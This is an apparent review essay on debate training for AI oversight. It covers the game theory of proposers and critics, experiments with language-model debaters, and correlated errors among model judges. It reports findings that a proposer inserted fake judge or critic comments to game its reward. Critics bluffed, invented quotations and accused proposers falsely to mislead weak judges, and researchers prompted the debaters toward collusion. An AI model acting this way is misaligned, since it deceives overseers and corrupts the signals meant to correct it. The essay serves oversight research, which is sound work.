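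The inspection game shows why this might help. A critic that adapts fully between the proposer's updates checks every answer when more than 4.8 per cent are flawed, and none when fewer are. Flawed answers then stop benefiting the proposer as soon as their rate passes 4.8 per cent, so the proposer stays close to that rate instead of swinging up to 24 per cent. But the critic keeps switching between checking everything and checking nothing, so its latest checkpoint might be useless as an overseer.

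Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, remove the need for the critic to adapt. The critic wins at once if it can show that the proposer's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise it picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities it can calculate from the argument. If the proposer says that two-thirds of studies support a claim and most don't, it must be lying about at least a quarter of the studies it counts as support, so a random pick among those has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a lie. Over three levels the chance is at least 1 in 64, and if the debate is repeated 300 times, the chance of catching the proposer is more than 99 per cent.

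Honesty is then a dominant strategy, meaning that it is each player's best choice whatever the other does. Li, Xun and colleagues say that such strategies are much easier to train in practice. But an honest proposer with a correct claim wins whatever the critic does, so the critic's reward still gives it no incentive to maintain its skill. The new rules make good criticism easier to learn but don't stop the critic from forgetting it.

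### A critic that may simply agree

Most theory of debate assumes that the debaters know how the judge decides. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) studied debaters who have to learn this from the verdicts. In each round, the proposer gives an answer and an argument, the critic replies, and the judge announces a verdict. The debaters know which rules the judge might be using, but not which one it is using, and they never see the true answer.

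In the simplest example, the same yes-or-no question comes up every round. The proposer has two possible arguments. If it uses the good one, the judge gives the true answer whatever the critic says. If it uses the bad one, the judge gives whichever answer the critic supports. The proposer starts with a random answer and a random argument, keeps them as long as it wins, and switches to an untried combination when it loses.

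| Proposer's choice | If the critic always agrees | If the critic always objects |
|---|---|---|
| True answer, good argument | Proposer wins and stays right | Proposer wins and stays right |
| True answer, bad argument | Proposer wins and stays right | Proposer loses and switches |
| False answer, good argument | Proposer loses and switches | Proposer loses and switches |
| False answer, bad argument | Proposer wins and stays wrong | Proposer loses and switches |

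If the critic always agrees, the proposer has a 1 in 4 chance of starting with the false answer and the bad argument, in which case it stays wrong forever. Lechner and colleagues conclude that it is wrong in at least a quarter of rounds on average. The average is closer to a third, because the proposer can also reach this combination after losing with the false answer and the good argument, which adds 1/4 × 1/3. It loses only a quarter of a round in total on average, so its record looks almost perfect.

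Lechner and colleagues judge each critic by its worst case, the largest number of rounds it could lose. Every critic loses every round against a proposer that already knows the true answer and the good argument. All critics therefore have the same worst case, so even one that always agrees counts as optimal by this criterion, as does one that always objects.

Measuring the critic's regret solves the problem. Regret here is the number of rounds the critic lost, excluding those it could not have won because the proposer gave the true answer with an argument that no reply could overturn. A critic that always objects has no regret in this example. The proposer loses with every combination except the true answer with the good argument, so it finds that combination after an average of 1.5 losses. On average, only one of those losses involves a false answer.

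The same idea gives a general limit on mistakes. Suppose the critic could not have won U of T rounds. The proposer was right in those U rounds, so it made at most T − U mistakes. One player loses each round, so T is the proposer's losses plus the critic's losses. The critic's regret is its losses minus the U it could not have avoided, so the proposer's mistakes are at most its own losses plus the critic's regret. If both are small, the two debaters can't both stay wrong for long.

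But the example doesn't show that ordinary training would produce a critic that always agrees. Reinforcement learning rewards the critic for the rounds it wins, not for its worst case. Objecting wins and agreeing loses when the proposer uses the bad argument, while the critic loses either way when the proposer uses the good argument to defend the true answer. If the critic objects even 1 per cent of the time, a proposer stuck on the false answer will have its first loss after about 100 rounds on average. The critic is rewarded for that objection, so it becomes more likely to object again.

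Training could still produce an agreeing critic for reasons described earlier, such as a lack of sampled objections that could be rewarded or a penalty that makes objecting unprofitable, but those explanations need separate evidence. Lechner and colleagues' theorem shows that a poorly chosen standard permits the critic to concede, but it doesn't show that the critic's reward encourages conceding.

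### Would cooperating debaters do better?

Lechner and colleagues give a second example in which opposed debaters can be wrong half the time even when each minimises its worst-case regret. It has one special question and infinitely many ordinary ones. The true answer to every ordinary question is no, but each has its own good argument, which the proposer has to guess. A proposer that meets a new question every round can therefore lose half its rounds, and no strategy guarantees fewer losses. On the special question, the judge announces the true answer whatever anyone argues.

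Suppose the special question comes up every round. Cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, because they learn the answer from the first verdict. The opposed proposer in the proof ignores the verdicts and keeps guessing at random, so it is wrong half the time. It still counts as optimal, because losing half its rounds is no worse than what could happen with ordinary questions.

We can infer little about the effects of opposition from this gap. A proposer that repeated the last verdict on the special question would have the same worst-case guarantee and would make at most one mistake. It would also win nearly every round instead of half, so reward training would favour it. Nothing in the rules prevents a player from learning. Lechner and colleagues describe learning as impossible for opposed debaters in such cases, but their proof shows only that a player can fail to learn and still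 meet the standard.

Cooperation would also be hard to train. In this theory, cooperating debaters both try to make as few mistakes as possible, and they choose arguments that reveal how the judge decides. Lechner and colleagues use the set of rules the judge might be using to calculate d, the smallest number of mistakes such a pair can guarantee. But the debaters never learn whether an answer was a mistake, so a trainer can't base a reward on mistakes when nobody can check the answers. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty but rejected the idea for a similar reason: without an independent test of honesty, the debaters could collude by making false statements that agree with each other.

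Judge errors cause problems even for debaters that cooperate. In one example, the judge gives the true answer for three of the four possible pairs of arguments. Debaters that choose arguments at random and go with the majority of past verdicts make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they play. If a random third of verdicts are corrupted so that they always give the false answer, the chance of a true verdict falls to 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, and the verdicts carry no information. No strategy can then be right more than half the time, and the debaters make 1.5 mistakes on average for every corrupted verdict.

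Corrupted verdicts can do more damage in other cases. With k of them, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to kd, and Lechner and colleagues give a method that makes at most 16kd mistakes on average. A learner that saw the labels directly, with k of them wrong, could limit its mistakes to k plus terms that grow more slowly.

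## What happened when language models were trained to debate?

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) describes the first debate training that made a judge more accurate. The questions were about short stories that the debaters could read but the judge couldn't. The researchers assigned one copy of a Llama model with 8 billion weights to defend the right answer and another copy to defend a tempting wrong one. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human verdicts, saw only their speeches and the passages they quoted. The researchers sampled two versions of each speech and trained the model to prefer the one that did better with the judge.

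The debaters improved. The final model won 82.5 per cent of its debates against the version that began this training, and quoted almost twice as much of the story. The judge's accuracy was 4 percentage points higher when the final model argued both sides. But refuting the opponent seemed to contribute little. The judge was as accurate after one round, in which nobody could reply, as after two. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the judge speeches for both answers from a model that had trained without an opponent and never saw the other side's case. The judge was right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for debates.

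These debaters did improve, but mostly at presenting evidence, while debate as a form of oversight depends on one copy exposing the other's errors. Each debater also had to defend its assigned answer, so the experiment couldn't have shown whether a critic would simply agree with its opponent.

### What a critic added on maths problems

Kenton and colleagues let the proposer choose its own answer and the critic choose whether to object. The maths problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school pupils. The debaters were a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. The judge solved 67 per cent of the test problems on its own. The debating model started slightly below this but soon passed it. Each debater could reason privately before writing the text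 that its opponent and the judge would see.

The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress, except in one comparison run where they replaced the judge's verdict with the true label. In another comparison, the proposer faced the judge without a critic. Its reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell. It had learned to insert comments written to look as if they came from the judge or a critic. These appeared in about 90 per cent of its solutions by 30 per cent of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60 per cent. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

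With a critic, the proposer still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but it didn't develop the same tricks. Its accuracy stayed near the peak.

| Source of the proposer's reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| True labels | 1 | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the judge alone and the true labels. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87 per cent probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is too high because they treated repeated attempts at one problem as independent. The four debate runs also used different word limits or prompts, and only one run used true labels, so it is unclear how much such runs vary. The steadier accuracy is probably more useful than the extra 2 points, because on problems without known answers nobody could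 tell when accuracy had peaked and stop training there.

To find out whether the judge was still doing its job, the researchers measured how well its verdicts matched the truth. If the judge accepts *a* right answers and *b* wrong ones, and rejects *c* right answers and *d* wrong ones, the Matthews correlation coefficient is

(ad − bc) / √((a + b)(a + c)(b + d)(c + d)).

The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one that guesses. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 6 of the 30 wrong ones. The coefficient is 0.69. If the proposer then learns to fool the judge, and the judge accepts 69 right answers and 27 wrong ones, the coefficient falls to 0.20. The proposer's reward rises from 0.69 to 0.96, and the judge is still right about 72 of the 100 answers, which might look acceptable. In the real runs, the coefficient fell steadily without a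 critic and stayed high for much longer with one.

Two other changes to training made the results worse. The proposer learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge had to choose between two solutions. When the proposer had to write numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then dropped quickly. Giving the judge an easier format therefore did not work as a substitute for an opponent.

### From conceding to objecting

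Early in training the critic often conceded. Its usual prompt encouraged this by calling it an "Honest Broker" and telling it to confirm correct solutions. By late in training it rarely conceded, because the reward had overridden these instructions. Training with another prompt, which told the critic to make the strongest possible case against every solution, produced the same behaviour.

A critic that concedes usually earns almost nothing, while an objection that wins one of the judge's eight votes earns 0.125. The critic learned to object that a problem's wording was ambiguous, for example about whether it allowed complex numbers. This sometimes won it a few votes but rarely a majority.

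Averaging the votes made such weak objections worthwhile. An objection with a 10 per cent chance of winning each vote, independently of the others, would receive an average reward of 0.1. If the critic were rewarded only for winning at least five of the eight votes, the same objection would succeed about once in 2,300 debates, and a critic that always conceded might never learn that objecting could be rewarded.

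The fall in concessions is the opposite of what happened in Lechner and colleagues' example, where a critic that always agreed could leave the proposer wrong forever. But it doesn't prove that criticism has improved, since a critic that invents errors also concedes less. Kenton and colleagues found that late in training, the critic sometimes pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped or failed to justify, and sometimes quibbled.

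### When both players stopped improving

The average reward couldn't show when the players stopped learning, so Kenton and colleagues used cross-play, matching each checkpoint against opponents from the same point in training and from points 5 per cent of the run earlier and later. Later proposers won more often against the same critic until about 40 per cent of the way through training, and later critics won more often against the same proposer until about 25 per cent. After those points, neither player improved consistently, and the researchers saw no clear cycling.

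The proposer's accuracy levelled off at about the same point as its win rate. This agreement matters because the judge decides the win rate but doesn't affect the accuracy figure. The evidence about the critic is weaker, since its win rate could have risen through better criticism or more effective bluffing. Because the matches covered only neighbouring checkpoints, they can't show whether the final critic had lost a skill that a much earlier one had.

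Both players levelled off below what the model could do. The proposer's accuracy was 2.6 points lower than in the run with true labels. To test whether the critic also had unused ability, the researchers froze a proposer and trained only the critic, using true labels in two ways. In one, the critic earned reward for correctly stating whether a solution was right, and it learned to do this reasonably well. In the other, it earned reward only when the judge reached the true verdict, and it improved slowly.

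The model could therefore learn to recognise wrong answers more easily than to convince the judge that they were wrong. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge was too noisy for the critic to learn much from, or too hard to persuade. This makes the judge a likely bottleneck, although the second experiment also required the critic to defend correct solutions, which it never had to do in a debate.

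Judge errors alone could account for the plateau. If the judge consistently preferred a wrong answer on 26 of every 1,000 problems that the proposer could otherwise solve, training would teach the proposer those wrong answers and produce the whole 2.6-point gap. The players might then be at an equilibrium of the game they were actually playing, which rewards whatever convinces this judge.

Kenton and colleagues say they can't explain the plateau, and there are other possible causes. The two roles share weights, so learning one may interfere with learning the other. The verdict also depends only on the final answer, so a critic that finds a faulty step may still have to solve the whole problem to know whether the answer is wrong. That would remove part of the advantage a critic is supposed to have.

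The players could also have been stuck at a local equilibrium, each too weak to expose what the other was missing. Training the critic further against a frozen proposer, as Buhl and colleagues suggest, would help check this. The experiments with true labels don't test it, because they used a different frozen proposer and didn't reward the critic simply for winning.

### Critics that aim at the judge

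In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic's replies grew much longer, and it soon won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues report that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. This resembles the sorting lists that defeated every network and so gave the networks nothing to learn from. The critic also has a built-in advantage because it sees the solution before attacking it, while the proposer has to prepare for every possible objection.

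The researchers restored the balance by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reducing the critic's reward when it exceeded the limit. The penalty applied only to the visible text. The critic could still reason privately at any length, so the limit didn't discourage effort as the penalty in the effort contest did. Training went similarly under all three limits, but at 150 words the critic used more bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the debates.

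Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the players. Word limits stop a critic from overwhelming the judge, but they are a crude restraint, because a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error to a weak judge.

Bluffing got worse when the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed the critic. When the proposer could reply, it used capital letters and made accusations of its own.

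Even so, the weakened judge's verdicts were more reliable with a reply than without one, and the proposer became almost as accurate as it had with the ordinary judge and no reply. With the ordinary judge, adding a reply made no difference. These results show that debaters can behave badly and still give the judge enough information to reward the better answers.

Another team, whose experiment Kenton and colleagues discuss alongside their own, got a similar result. It trained a Qwen model with 30 billion weights on easier maths problems, again with a weaker judge. The proposer became more accurate, but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. The model could already solve most of the problems before training, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why the team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, or word pieces. That makes it hard to compare the size of the improvement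 with the one in their own experiment.

A proposer can improve even while its critic misleads the judge, because training compares the proposer's answers with one another. Training can work even if the judge rejects most correct answers, provided that it rejects wrong answers at a higher rate. The table gives a simplified example in which the proposer is right 80 per cent of the time and writes eight answers to each question, and the judge gives each answer one verdict.

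| Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Groups in which all eight verdicts are the same |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40% | 17% |
| 20% | 5% | 23% |
| 1% | 0.25% | 93% |

In the second row, the critic has persuaded the judge to reject four out of five correct answers. Even so, a correct answer is still four times as likely to succeed as a wrong one, and most groups still contain a useful comparison. In the third row, correct answers have the same relative advantage, but almost every group is tied. Averaging several verdicts on each answer would break many of those ties, but the average rewards for right and wrong answers would still differ by less than one percentage point.

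So an aggressive critic can be harmless to the proposer for a long time and then abruptly stop it from learning. This could explain why spurious objections didn't prevent improvement in one experiment, but the critic with no word limit ruined training in the other.

### Does the critic need to learn?

In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues froze the critics, which would avoid any aggressiveness that training causes. The results were similar to or worse than those without a critic, and they concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. The proposer may have learned to exploit the frozen critics, as Pollack and Blair's networks could with frozen backgammon opponents.

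Preliminary runs that allowed draws were also no better than training without a critic. This is weak evidence that the debaters colluded, although Pollack and Blair associated endless draws with collusion. Kenton and colleagues don't report how often the debaters drew or what reward a draw earned, and allowing draws could have made the judge's verdicts less informative even if the debaters tried just as hard.

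Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found less need for a trained critic. It approximated training with best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes many responses to the same question and researchers select the ones that would earn the most reward, without changing any weights. The group used 28 programming problems, visual puzzles and proofs in the formal language Lean that Claude Sonnet 4.6 got right less than 60 per cent of the time. For each question, Sonnet wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of every solution. After reading each critique, a weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, estimated the probability that the solution was right.

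The method then imagines drawing n responses at random, with replacement, and keeping the best. If there are N responses in total, the one ranked r from the bottom is selected with probability

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With N = 50 and n = 10, the chance of selecting the top solution rises from 2 per cent to 18 per cent. The critic's selection works the same way but favours the critiques that most reduce the proposer's chance of winning. The researchers can therefore strengthen selection for either player separately and measure the effect on the accuracy of the selected solutions.

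Without a critic, selecting solutions by the judge's score raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 points. On the programming problems, accuracy fell as the win rate rose. Adding a critic counteracted this judge hacking on the programming problems and the proofs, even when the critic's responses were chosen at random. Selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference in any of the three areas. A reply from the proposer helped with programming and puzzles but reduced accuracy on the proofs.

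Arcadia Alignment says that the results don't settle whether optimising the critic is useful, pointless or harmful, although they look like evidence that one side of debate training is unnecessary. The main reason is noise. With only ten programming problems, one that went from always wrong to always right would move the average by 10 points. Optimising the critic more could increase its effect, but it also makes that effect harder to measure, because selection then relies on fewer critiques. With n = 10, the five most damaging critiques out of 50 receive 65 per cent of the weight, compared with 10 per cent without selection.

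The researchers also had not pushed the proposer far enough to defeat an ordinary critic, which is when a better critic should matter most. To save money, they turned off the debaters' private reasoning. Critics often announced several flaws and withdrew them before reaching a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust them. The general pattern did hold for a second set of 30 questions, chosen at random from those Sonnet sometimes got right.

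The two teams' results are compatible. Best-of-n sampling starts over with each question, so the proposer can't learn a trick on one problem and use it against the same critic on the next, whereas reinforcement learning gives it thousands of chances to do so. The choice of models could also matter, since *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at recognising correct answers.

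The answer would affect how much mutual stagnation matters. A frozen critic can't get worse at finding errors or gradually stop challenging the proposer. If it were good enough, developers could avoid those problems, but they would have to replace it whenever the proposer learned to get errors past it.

### Estimates that stayed near one half

The prover-estimator rules are meant to make criticism easier, because the critic only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. Guan and Hou tested these rules in *When Debate Fails* (2026), using questions about long stories from the collection that Arnesen and colleagues used. The proposer and critic were separate copies of a small Llama model with 1, 3 or 8 billion weights. A stronger model checked the final subclaim in each debate.

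The critic trained after every round of debates to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between its estimate and the truth (1 for a true subclaim, 0 for a false one). The proposer trained after every fifth round, in line with the theorists' advice to update the critic more often. It was rewarded for finding subclaims that the critic had misjudged and for reaching correct answers.

Neither player made clear progress. The smallest critic's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, and its Brier score fluctuated throughout. The proposer's average reward was mostly negative in the smallest model and close to zero in the larger ones. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-weight model, the critic's estimates were close to 0.5 at every level, although it could consult the story. The proposer's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support.

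Guan and Hou describe the players as collapsing into uninformative equilibria, but a critic that always answers 0.5 should be easy to exploit. Under the original rules, a proposer that knows a subclaim is true can say that the estimate is too low and gain 0.5. The critic could also lower its Brier score, which is always 0.25 for an estimate of 0.5. A critic that was right 80 per cent of the time and stated 80 per cent confidence would average 0.16. This may therefore not be a direct example of two weak debaters holding each other in place.

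Such a pair could be an equilibrium only for players who can't tell true subclaims from false ones. Even then, training would not have led them there, because the smallest proposer hardly changed. Guan and Hou measured how far its policy had moved from the starting model, and the measure stayed almost flat. They say a frozen proposer would probably have behaved much the same. That model trained for up to 100 rounds and its proposer was updated every fifth round, so the proposer received at most 20 updates, and a penalty kept it close to its starting policy.

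The data therefore show a failure to learn, most likely because the reward was too noisy and the models too weak. Guan and Hou argue that the failure reflects a mismatch between the theory's incentives and gradient training, not just small scale, but they also list small models, limited computing power and short debates among the likely causes. Their experiment can't separate these explanations. The game also wasn't strictly zero-sum, because the critic's reward depended only on the accuracy of its estimates and wasn't the opposite of the proposer's.

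### Truce, lost signal or aggression?

None of these experiments produced a clear truce. Kenton and colleagues came closest to testing for one when they prompted both debaters to start out misbehaving in front of the weakened judge. They told the proposer to give a wrong answer and the critic to lead the judge to the wrong verdict, which meant supporting wrong answers and attacking right ones. If both obeyed, the critic would protect the proposer's errors. At first, critics with this prompt often missed obvious mistakes or accepted plainly faulty mathematics.

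Training ended the arrangement. The proposer began to ignore its instructions and solve the problems, and its peak accuracy roughly matched that of debaters with ordinary prompts. The critic remained dishonest. It claimed to find arithmetic errors that didn't exist, and the judge believed many of these claims. The critic contributed little to the proposer's recovery, because proposers with the same instructions also recovered when they trained without a critic. Apparently, the judge rejected enough wrong answers by itself that correct answers earned more reward.

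Kenton and colleagues argue more generally that debate training can start with models that don't collude and then ensure that small steps towards collusion aren't rewarded. The disappearance of concessions supports this. But prompted behaviour is easier to unlearn than a habit acquired in training, and these results don't cover a model that already has a reason to protect its copy.

Cases where debaters lacked a useful learning signal are better documented. Guan and Hou's debaters never had one. The proposer facing a critic with no word limit lost its signal, but that happened because the critic had learned to overpower the judge. Among models capable enough to learn from debate, the most common failure so far is aggression aimed at the judge.

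A plausible reason is that a critic can practise the same bluff in every debate, but can practise finding genuine errors only when the proposer makes one. Kenton and colleagues found that rewards from a judge carried over from training problems to new ones much better than rewards from true labels did. They suggest that a weakness in the judge can be exploited on almost any question, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to the problem.

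Suppose a bluff wins one vote in ten whether or not the answer is right, while an accurate objection wins four votes in ten but is available only when the answer is wrong. If the proposer is right 75 per cent of the time, each strategy wins the critic 10 per cent of votes overall. If the proposer improves to 90 per cent, bluffing still wins 10 per cent, but accurate objections win only 4 per cent. As the proposer improves, the critic therefore has more incentive to mislead the judge than to find real errors.

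## What does oversight lose when both sides are the same model?

Debate training is meant to produce a critic that reports every error it can find. If the critic is a copy of the proposer, oversight could still fail in two ways. The critic might share the proposer's misconceptions and miss its errors, or it might detect the errors but not report them because both copies have a goal outside the game.

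### Blind spots in common

Suppose a proposer gets 20 per cent of questions wrong. If an independent critic misses 30 per cent of those errors, then 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 per cent of all answers, are errors that the critic misses. If the critic is a copy of the proposer and misses 80 per cent of the errors, the figure is 16 per cent.

The second critic need not be less accurate overall. A critic can fail on 30 per cent of all questions and still fail on 80 per cent of those the proposer gets wrong, if its failures cluster there. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for this overlap. If two models fail at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, both fail on a share of questions equal to

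p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

With failure rates of 20 and 30 per cent, the first term is 6 per cent, and a correlation of about 0.55 raises the total to 16 per cent. The total can't exceed the lower failure rate, here 20 per cent.

### How similar are models' mistakes?

Two accurate models agree on most questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. If each is right 90 per cent of the time, chance alone would make them both right or both wrong on 82 per cent of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, allowed for this by measuring

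(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

In this example, models that agreed on 91 per cent of questions would score 0.5, and unrelated models would score 0. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each option and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

The researchers sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each with similarly accurate models from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more alike their mistakes were. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend, and also reports that errors overlap more between models that share a developer, an architecture or a similar size. On questions with three wrong options, two related Llama models chose the same wrong option 97 per cent of the time when both were wrong. If they had picked wrong options at random, they would have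 matched a third of the time.

Models also give higher marks to models that make similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether other models' answers were right. One judge, a Qwen model with 72 billion weights, accepted 71 per cent of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model, which had scored 41 per cent on multiple-choice versions of the questions. It accepted 67 per cent of the answers from a Llama model that had scored 51 per cent. Across the nine judges, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. They could not show that similarity causes the leniency, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar without also changing its abilities.

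Gorbett and colleagues found that taking the critic from another family of models, as these results suggest doing, helps surprisingly little. They tested 15 models, with 1.7 to 405 billion weights, on true and false claims from five datasets. They read each model's verdict from its internal activity with a simple classifier, called a probe. With one type of probe, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

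The formula helps explain this. If two models each fail 20 per cent of the time, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces their shared failures from 9.8 to 8.2 per cent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering both failure rates to 15 per cent reduces shared failures to 6.8 per cent. A modest gain in accuracy can therefore matter more than a change of family. Shared failures also varied between individual pairs, from 0.5 to 29 per cent.

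### Checking a copy's answers

The claims in that experiment came from datasets, whereas a critic in self-play checks answers from a copy of itself. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verification Mirage* with six models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six, without knowing which model had written them. Even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, all six models accepted their own errors more readily than other models' errors.

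The effect multiplied the odds of acceptance by between 2.32 and 8.53. A model that accepts 30 per cent of a stranger's errors would therefore accept between about 50 and 79 per cent of its own. If the proposer is wrong 20 per cent of the time, between 10 and 16 per cent of all answers would be errors that the model failed to catch. The opening example is close to the worst of the six models. Medical images are also an unusually hard case, since the models accepted wrong answers much less often on general images.

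Hiding the proposed answer and asking the model to solve the problem again did not help much, because the model repeated the same error, or a compatible one, 79 per cent of the time. A more specific check reduced false acceptances by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that only hid the answer. The model first identified a visible detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from a rival. It then looked for that detail in the image without seeing either answer, and accepted the proposed answer only if the detail supported it. Such checks may therefore recover some of the loss from using a copy, without a second model.

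In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on text problems and measured how much more accurate a model's answers become if it keeps trying until a checker accepts one. In the opening example, suppose both critics accept all 80 right answers out of 100. The independent critic also accepts 6 wrong ones, so 93 per cent of the answers it accepts are right, a gain of 13 points. The copy also accepts 16 wrong ones, so the gain is only 3 points.

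In the experiments, models gained least from checking their own answers, more when a model from the same family checked them, and most when a model from another family did. More accurate models were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. One reason may be that they already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 per cent of answers from Qwen3 models and 73 per cent of those from DeepSeek models, but in only 1 to 2 per cent from two older families. A model that misses an error while solving a problem has a good chance of missing it again when it checks the finished answer.

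A copy isn't always the worst choice of overseer, because how hard an error is to spot can matter more than which model made it. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tested models on difficult mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching its own errors, but GPT-5 caught a larger share of its own errors than of Gemini's. All the models most easily caught errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three.

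Lu and colleagues found a clear benefit from using a judge from a different model family, while Gorbett and colleagues found almost none. Models in the first study judged one another's reasoning, whereas those in the second judged claims that none of them had written. A plausible explanation is that a copy has the same gaps in knowledge as the model it judges and is also too easily persuaded by reasoning like its own. A model from another family avoids the second problem but often has the same gaps.

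### When a copy is still a useful critic

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one model with no debate training played both proposer and critic, and a weaker model judged. The tasks were programming problems and abstract puzzles with known answers. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the proposer argues for its answer and nobody objects. They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

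The critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of debater and judge. In those three, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Two independent consultants did no better than one critic on the programming problems, so the benefit didn't come simply from more computing power.

A copy of the same model can help because checking is often easier than solving. The debating models solved roughly 60 to 74 per cent of the problems but correctly classified 76 to 91 per cent of the answers. However, checking was easier in all five pairings, including the two where the critic made no difference. In those two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

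The judges in those two pairings also checked less when they had a critic. Among the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, one judge had worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 per cent of cases without a critic. With a critic, it did so in only 16 to 31 per cent and mostly summarised what the critic had written. With only five pairings, the researchers could not separate these two causes from general differences in ability.

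The critics' mistakes were mostly accepting wrong answers, as one would expect if they shared the proposer's blind spots. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, debate training pushed the critic towards objecting too often. A trained copy could therefore both miss the errors it shares with the proposer and report errors that don't exist.

### People and panels as judges

Even an accurate objection fails if the judge shares the proposer's misconception. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared 507 people with several models as judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technical developments, one defending a true statement and the other a false one. Judges chose between the statements before and after reading the debate.

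| Judge | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, after consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion weights, after a debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The improvements for people and GPT-5.2 were statistically significant, as was Gemma's decline, but Claude Sonnet 4's decline was not. The paper's title somewhat overstates the contrast. The people who read debates started below 50 per cent, so some of their gain could be a return towards chance. They finished 9 points ahead of the consultancy group, but with roughly 100 people in each group, that difference could be luck. The stronger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate had little room to improve their results. When the researchers instructed model judges to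 start from a true or a false belief, debate significantly improved the performance of two of the five commercial models.

The researchers also tested panels. When groups of people voted, with confident members' votes counting for more, their results improved from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Discussion after the debate added almost nothing. Voting did not significantly improve the results of model panels, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three.

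Discussion among copies tended to favour the majority, whether it was right or wrong. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, minority members who were right gave up their answer 16.5 per cent of the time, and those who were wrong did so 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels of different models, minority members gave up right answers 11.1 per cent of the time and wrong answers 27.8 per cent of the time. Discussion raised the accuracy of these mixed panels from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. Their members were also assigned different personas, so the improvement may not come from the difference in models alone.

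Correlation limits what any panel can add. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which makes them worth 2.2 judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The ten models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were worth about 3.5 judges.

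Choosing panel members for variety helps a little. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated how differently 38 models write by testing how well pairs of their responses compress together. Panels of five chosen for variety gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable panels.

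People's errors seem to overlap less than models' errors do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while the usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. A surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction, but this raises the correlation among people too. The lower overlap is one argument for keeping people among the judges, even when a model is more accurate than any one of them.

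### Why copies might hold back on purpose

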